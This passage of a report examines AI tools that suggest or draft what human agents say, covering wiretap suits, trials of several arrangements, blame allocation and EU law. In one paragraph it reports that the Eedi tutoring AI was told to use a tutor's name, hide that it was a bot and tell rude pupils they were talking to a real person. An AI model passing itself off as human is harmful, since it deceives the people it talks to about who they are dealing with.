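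In June 2024 the court dismissed the complaint but allowed Ambriz to amend it. It found that an exemption for telephone companies and their agents barred the claim, Top Class Actions (2025) reports. On 10 February 2025 the same court let an amended version proceed and adopted the capability test, according to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025). The judge reasoned that Google's terms gave it a conditional right to use the data, which would make no sense if Google could not use it. The plaintiffs did not have to show that Google had used their calls.

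That ruling decided only that the case could go on, and the two sides are still arguing over whether it should. The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint in 2026, covering calls to Home Depot, Uber and Discover as well as Verizon. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that Google moved to dismiss it in June, arguing that these companies had told callers that outside providers record and assist with calls. MLex's *Google must face amended US claims in wiretap case, plaintiffs say* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs replied in August that Google needed consent of its own and could not rely on its clients' policies. Google filed its final written argument on 10 September.

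*Galanter v. Cresta Intelligence*, filed in June 2025, concerns whether the usual recorded notice tells callers enough. Judy Galanter accepts that she heard her call might be "monitored or recorded for quality purposes". She argues that the notice did not disclose that Cresta, a vendor of live conversation tools, would analyse the call and could use it to improve its own products. She wants $5,000 per call under each of two statutory sections, and Fisher Phillips' *AI Call-Monitoring Lawsuits Are Heating Up* (2025) estimates that a class action could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. No court appears to have published a ruling yet on whether the notice was enough.

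Courts have ruled both ways in similar cases. Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025) reports that in August 2025 a second federal judge in northern California adopted the capability test, in a suit over an AI that takes pizza orders. Six months earlier, another judge there had dismissed a suit against the call-software company Talkdesk. Inside Class Actions' *Recording of Customer Service Call Not Private or Personal Enough* (2025) reports that the judge found conversations with clothing retailers were not private or personal enough for the callers to sue in federal court. By that reasoning, someone who called a clinic might still be able to sue.

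Callers in many other states have a weaker case, because federal law generally allows a call to be intercepted if one party consents, and the company on the call can give that consent. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim over AI that transcribed calls to dental clinics. The claim relied on the federal law alone (Holland & Knight, 2026).

As first drafted in 2025, California's Senate Bill 690 would have ended these private suits under sections 631 and 632 over recordings made for a "commercial business purpose". Fenwick's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* explains that this draft stalled, and that the version passed in August 2026 covers only a separate provision used against website tracking.

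Even if the callers won their suits completely, listeners might not learn much about suggestions. The suits concern who hears the call and what the vendor may do with it, not who writes the answers. A deployer could probably meet the callers' objection with one recorded sentence saying that an outside AI company processes the call and may train on it. The customer would then know that software was processing the call, but would still have no reason to think it was also suggesting what the worker should say.

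## Other ways to divide the work between human and AI

When an AI privately suggests what to say, the human speaker does the talking and can ignore the suggestions. A deployer could instead have the AI write each message for a human to approve, let the AI talk while a human supervises, or let the AI work alone. No trial has compared all four arrangements on the same conversations, so the evidence comes from separate studies.

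### Approving each message

Hundreds of British secondary schools use Eedi's maths website, where pupils who get stuck can chat with a human tutor. In May and June 2025, Eedi and Google DeepMind tried letting an AI write the tutor's side of some of these chats. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports the results for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15.

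When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the site opened a chat and decided at random whether the tutor would write the messages or review drafts from LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Tutors who reviewed drafts had to approve, edit or replace each one before the pupil saw it. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 74.4% of the 3,617 drafts unchanged and altered only one or two characters in another 2%, usually to remove an emoji. Their most common reason for editing was pace (44% of edits), because LearnLM tended to keep questioning pupils who already had the answer and wanted to leave.

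When the tutors later reviewed the drafts they had edited or rewritten, they found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They did not review the 2,691 drafts they had approved unchanged, so the trial did not measure how many errors they missed.

Pupils learned at least as much from the reviewed AI as from tutors working alone. 93.0% of pupils corrected their mistake after chatting with the AI, 91.2% after chatting with a tutor alone, and 65.4% after getting only a pre-written hint. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% succeeded after chatting with the AI and 60.7% after chatting with a tutor. The 5.5-point difference could be chance, since the plausible range ran from 1.4 points worse with the AI to 12.4 points better. No pupils received unreviewed messages, so the trial can't show how much the tutors' checking contributed.

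Reviewing also left tutors little time per message. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors could handle 3.5 chats at once when reviewing and 2.3 when writing. The reviewed chats lasted longer, at 5.1 minutes on average, so the estimated number of chats per hour rose by only 16%. A tutor reviewing 3.5 chats at once has about 87 seconds for each chat, or roughly 11 seconds for each of about eight messages. Alibaba's speakers took six to eight seconds to accept or reject a suggestion.

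Approval differs most from private suggestions when the human stops paying attention. A speaker who ignores the cards carries on in his own words, so errors on the cards don't reach the listener. A reviewer who stops reading can keep up only by approving every draft. Suppose 10% of drafts were wrong and reviewers approved those as readily as Eedi's tutors approved drafts in general. About 74 errors per 1,000 drafts would reach the listener unchanged, compared with 19 for Alibaba's suggestions under the same assumption. LearnLM's real error rate was probably much lower than 10%, but the comparison shows how much more approval depends on careful reading.

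Based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that correcting a draft may also take physicians longer than writing a reply themselves. This gives a busy reviewer a reason to let a mediocre draft through.

In some conversations, the other person can wait while a human checks the AI's work. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical AI that interviews the patient but gives no individual advice. A physician reviews the case later and authorises the diagnosis and plan. Unlike private suggestions or Eedi's system, this lets the human check the AI's work without the pressure of a live conversation. It would suit a refund request, but not a call from someone whose husband has stopped breathing, because that caller can't wait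 for a review.

### Supervising an AI that talks

A few months after its trial of suggestions, Alibaba tested an AI that talked to customers itself. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. For the second half of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI on standard requests and handled all other chats themselves. The other workers handled all their chats themselves. Standard requests made up about 6% of chats.

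A supervisor could watch the AI's chats on a separate screen and take one over at any time. Workers had about three chats open at once, so Alibaba didn't rely on them to notice trouble. One program checked for requests the AI couldn't handle, and another checked for signs of customer frustration. Either program could hand the chat to the worker, who then had to finish it.

Across all chats, service became about 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings or repeat contacts. Chats about the standard requests that the AI took on became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five. Repeat contacts in those chats rose by 2.3 percentage points in an analysis by day, which could be chance, and by a statistically significant 2.5 points in a second analysis by hour. These results don't show that the AI resolved problems as well as people did.

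Ratings of the workers' other chats rose slightly, by 0.09 points, and workers switched away from these chats less often, apparently because the AI had taken over some of their work. A deployer that looked only at overall averages would miss both changes.

Workers took over the AI's chats 65% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared both the chats that workers took over and those they left to the AI with similar ones that humans had handled from the start.

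| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a request beyond the AI's ability | 44% | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Software flagged an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6.0 points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points, borderline | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.86 |

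*Changes in length are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.*

Human help worked well when the AI got a request it couldn't handle, but poorly once the customer was upset. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to timing. The software usually flagged technical problems early, while customers were still fairly calm, but flagged frustration late, after several failed exchanges. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative also tended to do so early.

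Workers also made less effort with customers who were already upset. After taking over, they sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical flag. They replied more slowly and were less likely to volunteer explanations or follow up, though they showed about as much empathy. Wang and colleagues suspect that workers saw these chats as beyond saving. Pay may also have discouraged them, since standard requests did not qualify for the quality bonus that applied to their other chats. But that rule covered technical problems too, so it can't explain why workers did less for upset customers in particular.

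The figures for upset customers probably make the rescue look worse than it was. The researchers matched chats on how they began, including the mood of the customer's first message, but the flagged group contains only customers who later became upset, while the comparison group includes many who stayed calm. Even an excellent rescue would leave the flagged group with lower ratings. The opposite bias applies to the chats in which nobody stepped in, which were presumably the smoothest, yet customers still rated them 0.86 points lower. Because these customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, Wang and colleagues think they disliked the AI's manner.

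Supervision can be much closer than Alibaba's. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical AI, AMIE, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. A physician watched each text chat from start to finish over a shared screen and was told to interrupt if the patient was in danger or distress, asked to stop, or could be harmed by what the AI wrote. No physician had to stop a chat. Supervisors made three remarks to patients, one to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

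Each physician could follow every line of the chat and talk to the patient straight afterwards to correct mistakes. But a clinic saves little by paying a physician to watch a chat she could have conducted. The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats, but the true rate of dangerous chats could still be as high as about 3%, and the study couldn't test whether they would recognise one.

### When a human adds to the AI's accuracy

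The case for letting the AI work alone depends on whether a human improves its answers. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, human and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone. Together they did better than the human alone when the human was stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.

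The same researchers repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers. They report differences as g, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), as in their earlier analysis. Combinations did better when the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show that this was the cause.

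"The better of the two" is a demanding standard. In a small experiment, either the human or the AI may do better partly by luck, so picking the winner afterwards overstates its performance. Results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one call centre. Still, the loss has now appeared in two largely separate sets of studies.

A short calculation explains why the human's job gets harder as the AI improves. Let a be the AI's accuracy, f the share of its right answers that the human spoils, and c the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. Then:

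combined accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

A human reviewer improves on the AI's accuracy only if c ÷ f is greater than a ÷ (1 − a), where c is the share of wrong answers she corrects, f is the share of right answers she spoils, and a is the share of answers the AI gets right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At 95%, she must be more than 19 times as likely, so if she spoils 2% of right answers, she has to correct 38% of the wrong ones to break even. At 99%, spoiling 2% of right answers adds more errors than she could remove by correcting every wrong one.

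Average accuracy isn't always the right goal. A nurse who overrules ten pieces of sound advice about colds but catches one missed case of diabetic ketoacidosis has lowered average accuracy and may have saved a life. She may also know things the AI doesn't, which raises c.

A model that does well on its own can also lose most of its advantage when people consult it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what care they needed. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, a lower rate than people without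 chatbots achieved.

Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message lacked details the model needed. People then often left the right condition out of their final answer. They also filtered out few of the wrong suggestions, since 34% of the conditions the models suggested were correct, compared with 39% of those people finally listed.

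The study's 95% figure comes from 2024 models reading a complete written case, which no patient provides. It doesn't show that an AI working alone with patients would be right as often, because the AI would still have to draw out the symptoms they forget to mention. AMIE, which ran on newer models and was set up to ask questions, listed the eventual diagnosis among its possibilities for 90% of the Boston patients. Physicians who later saw the same patients still produced more practical and cheaper treatment plans than AMIE did.

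### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What the human sees | When the human can step in | Who holds the context | What the listener usually knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private suggestions | The whole conversation and the card | Before speaking, within seconds | The speaker | That she is talking to a person |
| Approval | The conversation and each draft | Before each message, within seconds or after a pause for review | Both, if the reviewer follows the conversation | Often only the human's name |
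| Supervision | Parts of several chats, or all of one | Usually after the AI has written something wrong | The AI, until the human takes over and catches up | Varies |
| AI alone | Alerts and logs | Afterwards | The AI | That it is an AI, where the law requires disclosure |

Eedi's pupils knew slightly more than the table suggests. When they agreed to take part, they learned that tutors might use AI, but the chats looked the same whether or not tutors did. The AI had instructions to use a tutor's name and not reveal that it was a bot. The instructions included a sample reply telling rude pupils that they were speaking to a real person.

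People can still oversee an AI that works alone. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an automatic safety alert, and staff reviewed every alert within two hours. That may be fast enough for someone whose mood is slowly getting worse, but not for someone in immediate danger.

Private suggestions are the better safeguard when the speaker has his own evidence and a mistake would be hard to undo. He can correct "fifty" to "fifteen" before the customer hears anything, while a supervisor has to notice the mistake, read back through the chat and win back an annoyed customer. He can also ask about a symptom the patient forgot. If he misses a card, the conversation continues as it would have without the software, as it did for the Copenhagen dispatchers who ignored correct warnings.

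These advantages disappear when the speaker has nothing to check the card against, as with a trainee who reads out every one. The customer then hears the AI's answer in a human voice and has less reason to question it than if it came from a chatbot that identified itself as one. For routine questions, a disclosed AI with a quick route to an experienced human would probably serve the customer better. For a decision that commits money or affects someone's health, the deployer could hold the AI's answer until a qualified person has checked it.

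## Who is responsible when the advice is wrong

A customer phones an online shop ten days after her lamp arrived. She doesn't like it, but she is about to go on holiday and asks whether she can send it back afterwards. The shop cut its refund period from thirty days to fourteen on Monday. It is now Wednesday, and the policy document the AI system uses for its suggestions won't change until Friday. The system suggests telling her she has thirty days, and the person taking the call does so. She posts the lamp on day twenty, and the shop refuses the refund and sends the lamp back. The wrong answer has lost her the $120 refund and $15 in postage, because with the right one she could have posted the lamp before her holiday.

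A court could probably decide easily who should compensate someone harmed by wrong advice, but deciding who deserves the blame is harder. The blame matters to the speaker, whose job may depend on it.

### What each party knew, controlled and gained

| Party | Knew | Could control | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | The customer's dates, and perhaps Monday's announcement | His own words, within his targets | An easier call |
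| Deployer (the shop) | The new rule and its starting date | The document, staff briefings, targets and refunds | Shorter calls, cheaper training and the $120 it kept |
| Vendor | That policy documents go out of date, but not that this one had | Whether the card shows the document's age | Licence fees |
| Model developer | That models repeat errors in the documents they receive | How closely the model keeps to its sources | A small fee for each use |

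The shop was the only party that both knew the new rule and could change the document. It also profited from the mistake, though perhaps nobody there intended it. The vendor could have helped by printing "last updated nine months ago" on the card. The model developer did little wrong, because the model reported the document accurately.

A different fault would shift responsibility. If the document had listed fourteen days and the model had still written thirty, the vendor would bear more of the responsibility, since it chose the model and should have tested whether answers matched their sources. If the transcript had changed "ten days" to "twenty" and the reply on the card had been to refuse her a refund, more of the responsibility would fall on the speaker, who had heard her say "ten."

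The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose an AI system takes its answers from an outdated document that gives a thirty-day refund period, and 500 customers ask about refunds between Monday and Friday. One person could correct the document in ten minutes. If speakers instead spent half a minute checking each answer against the document, they would spend more than four hours and still find the outdated period.

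### The argument that the speaker had the last word

The shop could reply that the wrong answer reached the customer only because the speaker chose to say it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. The speaker told the customer she had thirty days, and she relied on it.
2. He was free to say something else.
3. He could have found out that thirty days was wrong.
4. Whoever makes the last free choice before a harm, and could have known better, is responsible for it.
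5. So the speaker is responsible, and the shop and the vendor are not.

There is no dispute that the worker gave the advice, but his freedom to say something else depended on his workplace. The software let him ignore the card, but doing so would count against him under an adherence target. He would also have to defend his choice to a supervisor who could see that the card matched the document. Tutor CoPilot's users had more freedom because they saw suggestions only when they asked for them.

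The claim that he could have found out is weaker still. He had only seconds to decide, and automation bias would have inclined him to accept the card. More time would not have helped, because the link on the card led to the old rule. If the product had shown no source, he would not have had even a link to check. Otherwise, he had only his memory of Monday's announcement, assuming the shop made one and he was at work to hear it.

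The argument also assumes that the last person to act takes over the responsibility of everyone before him, but people don't usually judge that way. If a pharmacist puts the wrong tablets in a correctly labelled bottle and a nurse gives them to a patient, most of the blame belongs to the pharmacist. The nurse shares the blame if the tablets looked wrong and she gave them anyway. So even if the speaker was free and could have known better, that would show only that he was responsible too.

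He would deserve a real share of the blame if the shop had announced the new rule at that morning's meeting, the card had shown a nine-month-old date, and he had been able to put callers on hold without penalty. He would then have had a reason to doubt the card and a fair chance to act on it. He might also be to blame for a habit of reading cards aloud without thinking, although an employer that rewards short calls helps create that habit.

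### Blame for the nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also left a recurring problem with clogged pipes unsolved for weeks. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. The speaker in the refund call had similarly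 misleading information, since both the card and its source showed thirty days.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors never charged the company.

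Operators are not always blamed when a machine fails. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen showed that it had delivered no dose. The manufacturer was blamed in lawsuits and press reports. Elish points out that the technicians could not have seen the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of investigation.

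The speaker in the refund case couldn't see the fault either, but nobody will spend months investigating a complaint about a $120 lamp. A supervisor will play the recording and hear him give the wrong rule. By then the document will say fourteen days, so unless the shop kept a copy of the card, the mistake will appear to be his.

Elish's cases illustrate how misplaced blame arises, but they don't show how often it does. They concern public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

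Blame can also be hard to assign when many people contributed to a failure, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called "the problem of many hands" in 1996. In the refund case, one employee changed the rule, another had a backlog of documents to update, a manager set the handling-time target, and a designer at the vendor left the date off the card. Each can truthfully say that their own part would have done no harm without the others. The shop employs most of these people and is responsible for coordinating them, which is a good reason to hold it responsible rather than the one person whose voice is on the recording.

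### Experiments on blame

People sometimes blame the AI and so blame the human less. In *AI as a moral crumple zone* (Hohenstein and Jung, 2020), 113 students texted a partner about who should get a place in a lifeboat. The partner secretly worked for the researchers and followed a script, either cooperating or refusing to agree. Some students used WhatsApp, and others used Google's Allo, which suggested replies. Afterwards, the students divided responsibility for the outcome by percentage. The researchers analysed 98 of the conversations.

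When the conversation failed, students assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on WhatsApp but 64.0% on Allo. The AI's share was 7.5% in an average that excludes the most extreme answers. The shares had to add up to 100%, and students assigned themselves 20.1%, so the AI's ordinary average must have been about 16%, evidently because some students blamed it heavily. When the conversation succeeded, students gave the AI almost no credit, and the partner's share was about the same on both apps.

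The AI did nothing to deserve this blame, because the partner never used a suggested reply. Hohenstein and Jung suggest that students saw the AI as pushing their partner into uncooperative behaviour. The questionnaire may also have contributed, because only Allo users had "AI" as an option, and people may assign some blame to every option they see. That wouldn't explain why the AI got almost no credit for success. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the two groups whose conversations failed had 24 students each. The students were also annoyed with a stubborn partner, which is different from losing money through bad advice.

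If the finding applies to customer service, customers who know that software suggests what the speaker says may blame the speaker less when the advice is wrong. Most customers don't know, so the speaker takes all the blame. Telling customers about the software could therefore protect speakers, even if it reduces trust in the advice.

AI help may also weaken the apology that follows a mistake. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues tested reactions to messages labelled as AI-assisted in two studies with 399 people. Participants judged senders to be less warm when the labelled message was a thank-you or an apology, but not when it was a boast or blamed someone else. A customer who finds out that the same software drafted the speaker's apology may give him little credit for it.

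### Professionals who must own what they say

Some would reply to Elish that a professional who repeats bad advice should not be able to blame the software. A patient consults a doctor partly because the doctor knows enough to reject bad advice, is free to do so and could lose her licence for carelessness. If "the software suggested it" were a complete excuse, nobody would have vouched for what the patient heard.

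This reply is convincing when the professional has the knowledge, time and freedom to check. It then gives her a reason to refuse suggestions she can't assess, but it doesn't make her good at finding mistakes. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed most of the faulty drafts, although they were professionally responsible for their messages. Someone responsible for an answer should explain it, correct it and help put things right, but need not take all the blame.

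The refund speaker has no licence and little discretion, so he owes the customer less than a doctor owes a patient, but he should still be honest with the customer. If he doubts the thirty-day figure, he should say so, and if he remembers the new rule after the call, he should report the mistake.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that professionals can be blamed for rejecting AI advice as well as for following it. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either the standard treatment or an unusual one, and the doctor had followed or rejected its advice. People judged the doctor more favourably for following a standard recommendation than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, they judged the doctor no more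 favourably for rejecting it and giving standard care than for following it, so standard care was less of a defence when the AI had advised against it.

Radiologists face a similar problem. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) described to participants a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In a case about bleeding in the brain, about 73% of participants sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleeding, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if there was no AI. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms made them more lenient. Four in five alerts to the dispatchers in Copenhagen were false, and a jury that didn't know this might judge a dispatcher harshly for ignoring a correct one.

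In both studies, people read short descriptions and answered alone, without hearing lawyers' arguments or discussing the case as a jury, so the results are better evidence of first reactions than of verdicts. Still, a professional who expects such reactions has a reason to follow the AI even when her own judgement is better.

An Illinois law that took effect in August 2025 holds licensed therapists fully responsible for everything produced by the AI they use. Therapists may use AI for administrative and certain other supporting tasks, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, communicate therapeutically with clients, or detect clients' emotions or mental states. AI may produce treatment plans or recommendations only if a licensed therapist reviews and approves them. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000.

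The law is unclear on live suggestions in therapy. A therapist who reads a suggested question and decides to ask it has arguably reviewed and approved it. But the definition of permitted supporting tasks excludes therapeutic communication, and a regulator could decide that writing the therapist's next sentence counts as such communication. A card saying that the client seems depressed would be even riskier, because of the ban on detecting mental states.

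### Who has to pay the customer

The customer would naturally claim against the shop. In most legal systems, an employer must compensate people for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If the speaker works for an outside call centre, the shop will usually still be bound by what he says in its name. The shop was also careless itself, since it changed the rule on Monday but left the old document in use until Friday.

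*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024, is the closest well-known comparison. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly said that customers could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket, even after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both this and the argument that Moffatt should have checked the correct policy on a linked page. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

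Small-claims decisions like this one don't bind other courts, but the reasoning is conventional. The refund case should be easier for a customer to win because an employee spoke for the shop, but she may find it harder to prove what he said. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while a caller has only her memory unless the shop produces its recording.

Since January 2026, California law has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that someone else was partly at fault.

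The speaker is unlikely to have to pay damages. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's House of Lords held that an employer could recover damages from a lorry driver who had carelessly injured his father, a fellow employee, but British insurers later agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or deliberate misconduct. California generally requires employers to cover losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. But an employer can still give the speaker a warning, lower his quality score or refuse him a bonus. He can therefore become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame within the company even though the company has paid the customer.

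The shop's contract with the vendor mostly determines whether the shop can recover anything. Software contracts commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output, make the customer responsible for reviewing it, and cap the vendor's liability, often at a year's fees. Suppose the vendor's model, rather than the document, had been wrong, and 3,000 customers had each lost $120. The shop would owe them $360,000. If the contract capped the vendor's liability at $100,000, the shop would bear at least $260,000 of the loss.

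Such a contract doesn't take away the customer's claim against the shop, because she never signed it, but it can still affect the speaker. A vendor's terms require the deployer to review the output, and the deployer's rules can pass that duty on to its staff, who had the least say in any of these documents. Cisco's guide already assigns the duty to staff.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

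The EU AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't specify who compensates the customer. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the vendor, to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, deployers must also monitor the system and stop using it if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

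The refund speaker would be a poor overseer by this standard because an adherence target takes away some of his authority and an outdated document gives him little support. Naming him as the human in the loop would not be enough, but companies may be tempted to do only that. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* says that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight.

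The duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to an updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

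The duties do not apply to systems already in use before these dates unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. The European Parliament and Council also relaxed a training duty that covers all AI systems, including the refund software. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they must take measures to support that understanding.

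The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples that help classify suggestion systems. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* adds that lenders' systems are not high-risk if they are used only for customer service.

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Suggests refund answers in a shop's call centre | Probably not, since this use isn't on the Act's list |
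| Helps a lender's staff answer customers, and does nothing else | No |
| Listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition and alerts the call-taker | Yes |
| Only transcribes emergency calls and picks out keywords | No |
| Warns a worker of a possible mistake without telling the employer | No, unless its design pressures workers to produce more |
| Monitors or scores workers' performance | Yes |
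| Infers a caller's emotions from her voice | Generally yes |

The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a system's intended purpose falls under a listed high-risk use. A vendor can claim an exemption for a narrow or preparatory task, but not merely by requiring a human to approve the output. A system that alerts an emergency dispatcher, for example, remains high-risk even though the dispatcher makes the decision.

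DLA Piper (2026) warns that general-purpose AI marketed for high-risk uses may still be classed as high-risk even if the vendor's terms of service exclude those uses. The Commission's draft also treats connected components as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. If a vendor sells suggestions and worker scoring as a single package, the whole package could therefore be classed as high-risk.

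The European Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describe a food-delivery platform that suggests busy areas to its couriers. They place this system outside the high-risk category because couriers can ignore the suggestions without penalty and the platform keeps no register of who accepted or rejected them. This creates a difficulty for oversight, because a call centre needs records of rejected suggestions to find out whether speakers catch mistakes. If it uses the same records to score individual speakers, its system is likely to become high-risk. The example doesn't establish that record-keeping alone has this effect. The draft was open for comment until 23 July 2026.

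Some systems are illegal rather than high-risk. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the EU has banned emotion recognition in workplaces since February 2025. The ban would generally cover a product that infers boredom or irritation from a speaker's voice.

### New product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including cloud software, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in technically complex cases they can presume a defect or a causal link.

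The directive does not help the woman with the lamp, because it covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss. It might help a patient a good deal. If a clinician passes on a dangerous suggestion and the patient is injured, she could claim against the vendor. The vendor could not reduce what it owes her by arguing that the clinician should have caught the error, or exclude its liability to her by contract, so the last-word argument has little force in such a claim.

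The patient would still have to show that bad advice makes software defective. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column with instructions to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have been minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive, information is also not a product. A vendor could argue that a card is only information, and a patient could reply that software which produces dangerous instructions is itself unsafe. The horseradish ruling leaves room for that reply because the newspaper printed a columnist's advice, whereas a suggestion system generates its own advice for a particular patient.

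The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so claims based on carelessness remain a matter for national law.

### A fair division of responsibility

The deployer should compensate the listener in full, without making her work out which part of the system failed. It chose the software, wrote the policies, set the targets and benefited from the faster calls. It can also spread the cost over many conversations, which a listener with only one lamp cannot do.

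Contracts should let the deployer recover money from the vendor when the software caused the error, for example by inventing a number or hiding the age of a document. The liability cap should be high enough to cover an error that reaches thousands of people. The model developer can't know each shop's refund rules, so it should answer to the vendor only for faults it knew about and failed to disclose.

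The speaker should be responsible for errors he could reasonably have caught. He deserves blame if he heard "ten days" and read out an answer for twenty, or if he knew the new rule and stayed silent, but not if he repeated a rule that both the card and its source confirmed. A doctor or therapist should be responsible for more, provided the employer gives her the time and freedom to meet that responsibility.

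This division could weaken the speaker's check on the advice. If he knows he will rarely be blamed, he has less reason to read the card carefully, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts, and only he can catch some mistakes. The shop would pay for the resulting errors, but money is a poor remedy when the wrong advice concerns a child's illness.

An employer can partly answer this objection by rewarding speakers for checking and reporting doubtful cards, whatever the outcome of the call. It can also discipline a speaker who ignores clear evidence that a card is wrong without punishing one who had no such evidence. But the employer would then be judging what the speaker could have known, and it has an interest in blaming him. The speaker needs access to the card and the source as they appeared during the call, and a way to appeal the decision to someone who didn't set his targets.

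## What to record, test and audit

Quality reviewers in call centres usually work from recordings and transcripts of finished conversations. In the call about the unwanted lamp, a reviewer would hear the speaker promise a thirty-day refund period, although that policy had ended on Monday. She couldn't tell from the recording why he made the mistake. If the card showed thirty days and he read it out, the shop would have to correct a document. If it showed fourteen and he misread it, the shop would have to retrain him. If no card appeared in time and he relied on his memory, the shop would have to speed up the search.

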